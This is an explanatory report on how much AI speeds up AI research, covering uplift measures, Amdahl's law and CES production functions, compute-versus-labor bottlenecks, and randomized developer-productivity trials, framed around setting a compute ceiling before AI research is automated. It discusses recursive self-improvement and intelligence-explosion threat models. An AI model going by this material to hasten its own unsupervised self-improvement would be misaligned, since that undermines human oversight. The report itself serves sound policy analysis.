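# How much AI speeds up AI research, and what that says about how close automation is

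## What AI uplift is and why it matters for a compute ceiling

AI uplift is how much more work a person or team gets done by using AI, stated as a multiple, so an uplift of 2x means twice as much work. AI companies use their own models in research, mostly for writing code, and since 2024 several groups have tried to measure how much the companies gain. The size of the gain matters beyond productivity because models that speed up AI research help to produce better models, which may speed it up again, until at some point AI could do the research without people.

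Governments could try to stop short of that point with a compute ceiling, an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any one model (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it). A sensible limit depends on how far present models are from automating AI research. Nobody can measure that distance directly, so drafters have to start from uplift, the most direct evidence anyone has measured.

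### What a ceiling leaves free

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. More FLOP generally make a more capable model if training methods stay the same. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as researchers find better ways to train. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 led to a 700-fold cut in the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

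To put numbers to their model of AI progress, they assume that capability depends on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. (They also cite evidence that methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which would mean the two are not interchangeable.) They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). The values they take from Epoch's work imply that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, so ten times the algorithmic efficiency would too. A ceiling on training compute does not directly limit gains in efficiency, but it might do so indirectly, since methods have historically improved as compute has grown.

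A ceiling written in FLOP therefore loosens over time. In several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year or more. At 3x, after two years the best model trained under an unchanged ceiling would match one that initially needed nine times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Human researchers, lately with some help from AI, produced the gains behind those estimates. If AI could do all of the research, the gains might come much faster, and the ceiling would loosen faster too. So drafters have to ask whether a model trained at the ceiling with the methods of a few years from now could do AI research, not only whether today's models can.

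The comparison starts from the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Companies use some models internally before releasing them, so a drafter who looks only at public models may misjudge the frontier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that policymakers may need to fit regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. It also warns that the data needed for this have large gaps, partly because existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of what researchers do.

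### The work of an AI researcher

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. She has to decide whether the idea deserves machine time ahead of a dozen others. Then she writes and debugs the code for a test, collects the data, and launches the training runs. For a large experiment, she has to spread the work over many machines and watch for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues describe this monitoring as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions. When the runs finish, she reads the results and decides whether the idea was wrong, the test was bad, or the effect is real and worth a bigger run.

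Coding is a large part of such a week, though nobody seems to know how large. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models), assumes half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but stresses that he is uncertain. The other big input to AI research is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

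Automating AI research means automating all of this. An AI system that writes every line of code but cannot tell a promising idea from a dull one has automated only part of the job. The job may also change as AI takes over parts of it, for instance if people spend more of their time checking that experiments were set up correctly.

### Four multiples for one person

Published figures for uplift vary enormously. Kwa recounts that a METR trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed open-source software developers down by about 20%. In 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic reported being around 12 times as productive with its best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Models improved a great deal in between, which must explain some of the gap. But timing developers' work and surveying staff also measure different things. Uplift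 has several correct values, even for one person in one week, depending on what is measured.

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 8 hours coding a tool for the company's sales staff, 16 coding for experiments, and 16 on the rest of her research. Now she gets an AI assistant that lets her write any piece of code in a quarter of the time but helps with nothing else. She keeps her hours as they were.

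Her task speedup, meaning how many times faster she finishes a given task with AI than without it, is 4x for code and 1x for the rest. Her speedup for the whole week depends on whether we measure the work she did before AI or the work she does now. Her old work would now take her 22 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.8x. But she now writes four times as much code in the same hours, and her current week's work would have taken her 112 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.8x. In a note on how people change their tasks when AI arrives, METR (2026) shows that the gain in value should lie between those two figures if people divide their time well and judge correctly where AI helps them. People often don't, and METR acknowledges that the order could then reverse.

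The gap between the figures grows as tasks take less time. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits the day between documents, which AI does not speed up, and code changes, which it makes five times faster. The speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and the gain in value is 2.24x. The gap arises partly because people take on jobs they would not have bothered with otherwise, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which is slow to build by hand, quick to build with AI, and not very important to the project.

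Value uplift is meant to correct for this. It is how many times more valuable a person's whole output is with AI, after any change in the tasks she chooses. Suppose each hour of the invented researcher's old week was worth one unit, with 8 units from the sales tool and 32 from research. The tool is all code, so its output quadruples to 32 units. Research output grows by less because code is only half of what goes into it. The Cobb-Douglas function, a common rule in economics, raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. With two equal shares, quadrupling the code and leaving everything else unchanged multiplies research output by the square root of 4, which is 2. Research rises from 32 units to 64 and the whole week from 40 to 96, so her value uplift is 2.4x.

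Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total research output when computing power stays the same. The calculation excludes the sales tool, which leaves an uplift of 2x. In Kwa's version, an uplift of 2x means that AI is as useful as having all researchers work twice as fast at everything they do, which he distinguishes from having twice as many researchers.

AI progress as a whole speeds up even less, because it depends on computing power as well as labor. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace of that progress. If everyone at the company had the same 2x speedup, they would have twice as many experiments to run on the same number of machines. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the speedup of labor to the power of 0.55 and that of compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, the company's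 research acceleration would be 2 to the power of 0.55, or about 1.5x. Those exponents are one person's estimate, and different ones would change the result.

So the same assistant gives an uplift of 4x, 2.4x, 2x or 1.5x, depending on the measure. The researcher may well give a number near the top of that range when asked how much AI helps her because, in METR's experience, people commonly answer such questions in terms of speed. But someone drafting a compute ceiling needs the lowest number, 1.5x, to estimate how fast the ceiling will loosen.

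### Assistance and full automation

All four multiples apply to people using AI as a tool. Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all the work of developing better AI without human researchers, and at least as well as they would. Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage of the research.

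A company can have a large uplift and still be far from full automation. If the assistant made the invented researcher's coding 100 times faster, the square-root rule would give her a researcher uplift of 10x, but the company would still need her to decide what to test and what the results mean. Even 10x is probably too high, because if research needs code and judgment in fixed proportions, even instant coding could no more than double her output. The company would move toward full automation if AI took over the parts of her work that faster coding doesn't affect, and a single multiple can't show whether that is happening.

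For a compute ceiling, what AI can do seems a safer test than what companies let it do. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because they are slow to adopt the technology or because regulation slows them. But the drafters hoped to prevent a model that could do the research, even if its owner has not yet used it for that.

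Full automation may also be the wrong point to worry about. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before automating all of it. Trouble could therefore start before full automation, but it might also start later. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, a machine able to design better machines need not set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or because experiments have to wait for compute. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off. Drafters could reasonably set a lower ceiling in case trouble starts early, since a ceiling set too high may be hard to take back once someone has trained the model.

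### What each kind of study observes

No study measures how close AI research is to automation. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for and record how long the tasks take. This measures the speedup without guesswork, but only for the tasks participants brought. In contests, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) and human experts get the same research problem, and the organisers compare their scores. The agents work without human help.

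Studies of task length also look at AI working alone. Understanding AI reports that METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks, one of which, speeding up a program for testing stock trades, takes about eight hours. Models then attempt the same tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. It measures how long a task the model can handle, in skilled-human working time, but not how much AI speeds up anyone's research.

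Surveys, which are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies, record what people believe about their own gains. Company records show what people and their AI tools produced, such as the amount of code that went into use. Estimating uplift from this output requires guessing what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each change to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken an engineer without AI. It calls the result only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

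Another approach is to study the models instead of the researchers, by tracking whether scores such as the ECI now rise faster than they used to. This comes closest to measuring research acceleration, but it requires separating the effect of AI from the effects of more compute and more staff. Access to a company's internal data helps with that. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

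## How faster tasks turn into faster AI progress

Most published evidence is about how much AI speeds up tasks or people, but a limit set by computing power loosens at the pace of overall AI progress. Estimating that pace from the evidence takes three calculations. The first totals the time saved over a week in which AI speeds up only some of the work. The second accounts for people changing how they spend that week, and the third adds the effect of computing power. The calculations are simple, but each depends on numbers nobody has measured well, and reasonable guesses can change the answer severalfold.

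### The work AI leaves alone

Suppose a researcher spends half of her 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Her 20 hours of coding shrink to 2, the other 20 hours stay as they were, and the week's work now takes 22 hours. That is a speedup of only 1.8x. Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Improving coding tools soon adds little to the overall speedup. If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes her coding 100 times faster, her overall speedup is 1.98x, and even instant coding would only raise it to 2x.

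The formula also shows that companies at very different distances from full automation can report the same uplift. If a company reports 2x, its AI may do half the work with no human time and be useless for the rest. Or its AI may make every task twice as fast but be unable to finish any of them alone. Doing three-quarters of the work three times as fast, with no change to the rest, would also give 2x.

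If AI doubled its speedup on every task it already helps with, the company with half its work automated would stay at 2x, since that half already takes no time. The company with help on every task would reach 4x. So far, though, only the half-automated company has seen AI do part of the job alone. Telling the two companies apart requires looking at what the AI does on each task.

### What people do with the time they save

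Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Under that assumption, the researcher spends her 18 free hours on the same mix as before and produces 1.8 times as much of everything, including code. But code now takes less time to write, so she would probably write more of it for each decision she makes.

How much the extra code is worth depends on how research combines code with other work. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The Cobb-Douglas function, the source of the earlier square-root rule, has this general form:

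research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If β is one half and AI makes coding ten times faster, her researcher uplift is the square root of 10, or about 3.2x. She still spends half the week coding and produces ten times as much code, but each extra piece is worth less than the one before.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to how well code can stand in for other work. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") leaves the answer open:

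research output = [β × code^ρ + (1−β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ percent more of it relative to other work. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements. Kwa's strong example is left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, such as butter and margarine, also Kwa's example. In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ is exactly 1.

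Code would be a complement to a researcher's other work if AI could write the code for fifty experiments a week but she could make sense of only five. It would be more of a substitute if she could test all her ideas instead of spending time choosing between them.

Kwa derives the researcher uplift that follows if AI makes coding g times faster and people divide their time in the best way:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

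At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law again. For a researcher who used to code half the time, it gives:

| Elasticity σ | Code and other work are | Share of week spent coding afterwards | Uplift if coding is 10x faster | Uplift if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | needed in fixed proportions | 9% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.5 | complements | 24% | 2.3x | 4x |
| 1 | in between (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 3.2x | no limit |
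| 2 | substitutes | 91% | 5.5x | no limit |

So the same tenfold speedup on coding could produce an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.8x to 5.5x. Even a trial that measured coding time perfectly would not rule out most of this range.

How researchers divide their time can help narrow the range. If they code less than they used to, code and other work are probably complements, and if they code more, substitutes. Kwa points out that AI companies could measure this. From Anthropic's code output, he infers that σ is at least about 0.5, which would rule out the most pessimistic row. But all of this assumes that people spend their time where it most helps the research, and Kwa has some doubts about that, partly because writing code with AI is fun.

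### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt's rule, which turned an uplift of 2x into a research acceleration of 1.5x earlier, appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means researcher uplift, and compute means only the compute used for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so making both inputs ten times larger makes progress ten times faster. With compute unchanged, a research acceleration of 2x requires a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. The tenfold coding speedup gave a researcher uplift between 1.8x and 5.5x, which translates to a research acceleration between 1.4x and 2.6x.

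Greenblatt acknowledges that the exponents are rough, and he also finds a labor exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. A 2x research acceleration would require an uplift of 2.7x with an exponent of 0.7, or 10x with an exponent of 0.3.

Spending data can give a rough estimate of the exponent. If companies divide their money sensibly between people and machines, each input's share of spending should roughly match its exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method for research in general and gets an exponent of 0.7 for labor, because labor makes up around 70% of US research spending. But AI companies spend an unusually large share on machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models, and an exponent of a third would raise the required uplift to 8x. I would put more weight on the figure from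 AI companies than on the national one, but it can't determine the exponent either, because AI development costs are not quite the same as research spending.

Greenblatt's rule covers only the progress that comes from research. He credits about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. He estimates that a researcher uplift of 4x speeds up research 2.15x and overall AI progress 1.75x, and that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x. Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling are higher. According to Greenblatt, it is about 8x in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic, which reported a 4x productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt is very sceptical that a 40x uplift would only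 double the pace of progress, and suspects that Anthropic's 4x may not correspond to any exact notion of uplift.

A compute ceiling would change this calculation because training runs could no longer grow. If that removed a third of progress, research would have to go 1.5 times as fast to make up for it. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would require a researcher uplift of only 2.1x, provided companies keep their computing power for experiments.

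Experimental compute is also growing for reasons largely unrelated to AI assistance. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold and researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, with AI assistance contributing a factor of 2. Neither his estimate nor Greenblatt's accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so actual progress would speed up by less.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

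Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute. If the two are complements, fixed compute caps the pace of progress however many researchers a company has. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this cap for a CES function that weights labor and compute equally. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress can at most double in speed. An elasticity of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing, allows a speedup of about 6x, and 0.83 allows 32x.

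Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute can probably replace people. They got an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

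Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to be close in size to the largest models to be informative, and that such experiments take more compute as models grow. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

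It isn't obvious which version to believe. Taking model size into account changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the version with near-frontier experiments rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong wouldn't affect the estimates. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be off, and the near-frontier one badly so, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

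The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, just below 1, which indicates complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying research teams' staff and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

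*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that methods improve through experimental compute alone, so faster researchers would make no difference in its model. Forethought's note puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would allow a large acceleration before compute became the limit. Its best argument is that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments over the past decade, yet methods kept improving. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, since at zero no number of new researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the companies were also hiring quickly.

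### The last human bottleneck

Suppose AI takes over research tasks one by one, does them instantly, and leaves the rest to people. By Amdahl's law, the speedup is 2x when AI does half the work, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%. Once no human work remains, the formula puts no limit on the speedup. A company could therefore see only modest speedups for years and conclude that full automation was far away, even though most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

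In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland give a separate reason to expect a large speedup once AI R&D is automated. They ask the reader to imagine an AI company with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

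The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the gain from adding labor need not be as large as the loss from removing it. With equal weights and the elasticity of about 0.7 from manufacturing, a tenth of the labor would make progress 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labor would make it only 2.4 times faster. So someone could expect the slow company to do terribly and the fast one to gain only modestly.

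AI systems need computing power to run, which limits how much work they can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. If people are the equivalent of L researchers, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then research output can't exceed L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited AI labor. This limit generalizes Amdahl's law, which is the case σ = 0. Output also can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labor.

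That second limit could flatten the jump. If a company's AI systems can do nine times as much work as its human staff, total labor is ten times what it was, so uplift can't go above 10x. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, uplift is 2x when AI can do half of them and reaches 10x at 90%. Automating the last tenth adds nothing, because people have already moved to those tasks and are doing them fast enough to keep up. At an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, uplift is 4.2x when AI can do half the tasks, so more of the gain comes early. With far more AI labor, such as 99 times that of the human staff, uplift would again rise steeply as the last tasks were automated.

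Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which could hold progress back further. Greenblatt's rule converts a 10x researcher uplift into a 3.5x research acceleration, but he trusts it only for increases below about 30x. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, which AI could make at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, so progress may come in spurts that stall when the parts AI helps less with start to account for most of the cost.

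Full automation would probably speed up progress even without a self-sustaining jump. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* attributes this partly to the research workforce growing faster once it consists of AI systems. But each new generation of models could still take months to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists this as an obstacle, along with the shortage of compute for experiments. More efficient methods might shorten those training runs, and automated researchers would have good reason to look for such methods first.

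## Randomized trials with software developers

The calculations above start from how much AI speeds up coding, which randomized trials measure most reliably. With AI, developers in these trials have taken anywhere from less than half as long as without it to a fifth longer. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the participants and their tasks. A more recent problem for trials is that many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for pay.

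### Early trials that found gains

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request as text and return a correctly formatted reply, and participants could see the twelve automatic tests it had to pass.

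Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 56% less time, or a task speedup of 2.3x, but the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89% less time. Writing a basic web server is also an easy task for a language model, which has probably seen many examples in training.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers had a harder task, adding a message-logging service to ten files of code they had never seen. The half who could use three of Google's internal AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the other half took 114. After adjustment for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, the best estimate was that AI reduced the time by 21%. The interval ran from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result doesn't quite rule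 out that AI made no difference.

Both trials timed people on a task set by the researchers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary work instead in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They combined experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, according to MIT Sloan.

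Those experiments measured output by the number of pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. That number can go up without anyone getting more done, for instance if people split their work into smaller bundles. In all three studies, some of the researchers worked for a company that made the tool. None of the studies timed experienced developers on tasks from a project they knew well.

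### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

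Each developer first listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug repairs, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces.

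If the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among Anthropic's leading models at the time. If the coin flip didn't allow AI, they had to work without generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

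The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a task speedup of 0.84x.

The 19% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(time forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 for tasks where the developer could use AI and 0 for the rest. The fractional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Becker and colleagues included the forecasts because some tasks were much bigger than others, and the ones that got AI were by chance slightly bigger. Developers had expected these to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. A plain comparison of average times does not adjust for this difference and gives a slowdown of 34%. The formula uses logarithms, so it measures percentage changes and gives a ten-minute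 task as much weight as a ten-hour one.

### How fast the developers thought they were

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked at 1.25 times their normal speed, but they had worked at 0.84 times, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked for forecasts did no better. The 34 economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists expected 38%.

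The developers seem to have known roughly which tasks AI was more useful for, but not that it slowed them down overall. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

We can't correct other people's estimates by the same factor of 1.5, because the error doesn't always go in that direction. In the Copilot experiment, participants guessed that the tool raised productivity by 35%, which Peng and colleagues count as an underestimate. People who had used Copilot and people who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave similar guesses on average. Doing one task with the tool apparently taught people little about how much faster it had made them, which isn't very surprising, since they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

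### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so they describe this analysis as speculative.

The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

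Much of the AI's output wasn't good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. The size of the projects probably made this worse, as several developers found that the AI did badly on large files or changed unrelated parts of the code. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line kept old data working. The developers had that knowledge and were already fast on familiar tasks, and AI slowed them down more on those tasks than on less familiar ones.

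Still, the developers could have ignored the AI whenever it got in the way, so it should hardly have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as a separate cause of the slowdown.

One participant's experience is consistent with this. This developer maintains a web browser engine of about a million lines, and did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI, over several weekends. When asked to write tests, the AI kept ignoring conventions that were plain from neighbouring files. After the developer had worked on the prompt at length, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. When implementing a web standard, it tended to rely on outdated memories of the standard instead of reading the text. One model repeatedly added a constant that the standard didn't contain.

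Two of this developer's tasks with AI took more than four hours each, against forecasts of 30 minutes and one hour. But forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI, so a few large overruns don't prove much. The developer also found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a game. That may help explain why working with AI felt faster than it was. It may also be a good reason to use AI anyway, and 69% of the participants kept using Cursor after the trial.

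### Objections to the trial

A few weeks of practice probably wouldn't have removed the slowdown, though many readers suspected that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all of the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training, and those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. Becker and colleagues show in an appendix that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference.

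Much longer practice with Cursor might have made a difference. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. With only one such developer, it's impossible to tell whether this is because Cursor takes a long time to master or because the developer had become slower at coding without AI, which would make AI look better by comparison.

Another objection is that old, large, carefully maintained projects are among those where AI helps least. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They warn against applying the result to most software work and say it is consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. This may be largely why the early trials found gains and METR didn't. Better models alone can't explain the difference, because the early trials used older and weaker AI.

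The sample was also small. The interval only just excludes zero, and its width implies that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a limit of 0.5% for new causal claims, which this result would fail. The regression also treats the tasks as separate observations, so its interval mainly reflects chance differences in how tasks turned out, and less how the result might differ with 16 other developers.

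Becker and colleagues checked whether their methods had created the slowdown. The result barely changed when they timed the work from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports, or when they left out everyone who had failed to finish an assigned task. When they made extreme assumptions about missing review times, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. These checks make a measurement error unlikely, but they do little to address the limits of a small sample.

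It seems more likely than not that AI slowed these 16 developers down on these projects. The data are hard to reconcile with a large speedup like the one they believed they got. The trial is much weaker evidence about anyone else. It also left out people who would have refused to give up AI for half their tasks, and this kind of refusal became a far bigger problem in METR's next trial.

### The follow-up in late 2025

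METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing as tools improved. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again randomized each task after the developer had described it.

AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Negative values mean that tasks took less time, so both groups were faster with AI. METR reports the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would be a slowdown.

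Some people have shared the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, calls this a misreading. The 18% applies to only ten people. Both groups' intervals also include zero, so even taken at face value, neither result shows that AI helped.

The table puts the trials on a common scale, where a multiple below 1x means developers worked more slowly with AI. For the three-company experiments, it shows the change in the number of completed tasks, because nobody timed the tasks.

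| Participants | Work | Measured effect of AI | As a multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers, 2022 | Simple web server | 56% less time | 2.3x | 1.3x to 9.1x |
| 96 Google engineers, 2024 | Logging service in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | 1.3x | 0.97x to 1.7x |
| 4,867 developers at three companies | Everyday work | 26% more tasks | 1.3x | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Own projects | 19% more time | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
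| 10 of those 16, from August 2025 | Own projects | 18% less time | 1.2x | 0.92x to 1.6x |
| 47 new open-source developers, from August 2025 | Own projects | 4% less time | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.2x |

The evidence for a change since early 2025 is somewhat stronger than the evidence for a speedup. The result went from 19% more time to 18% less, a bigger change than chance would usually produce between two trials of this size. But the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who didn't, and they chose tasks under different conditions.

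### Why METR distrusts its own result

More developers than before turned the trial down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR was also paying less, $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made developers less willing to accept that condition. Those who declined presumably include many who expect the most from AI, so the trial may have missed the developers who gain the most from it.

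Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks. Eight would take her 2 hours each without AI, and AI cuts that by 10%. The other two would take 20 hours each, and AI cuts that to 2 hours each. If she submits only the eight small tasks, the trial finds that AI saves 10% of her time. If she submits all ten, the method of METR's first trial, which gives every task equal weight, would put the saving at about 42%. Her total working time would fall by even more, from 56 hours to about 18.

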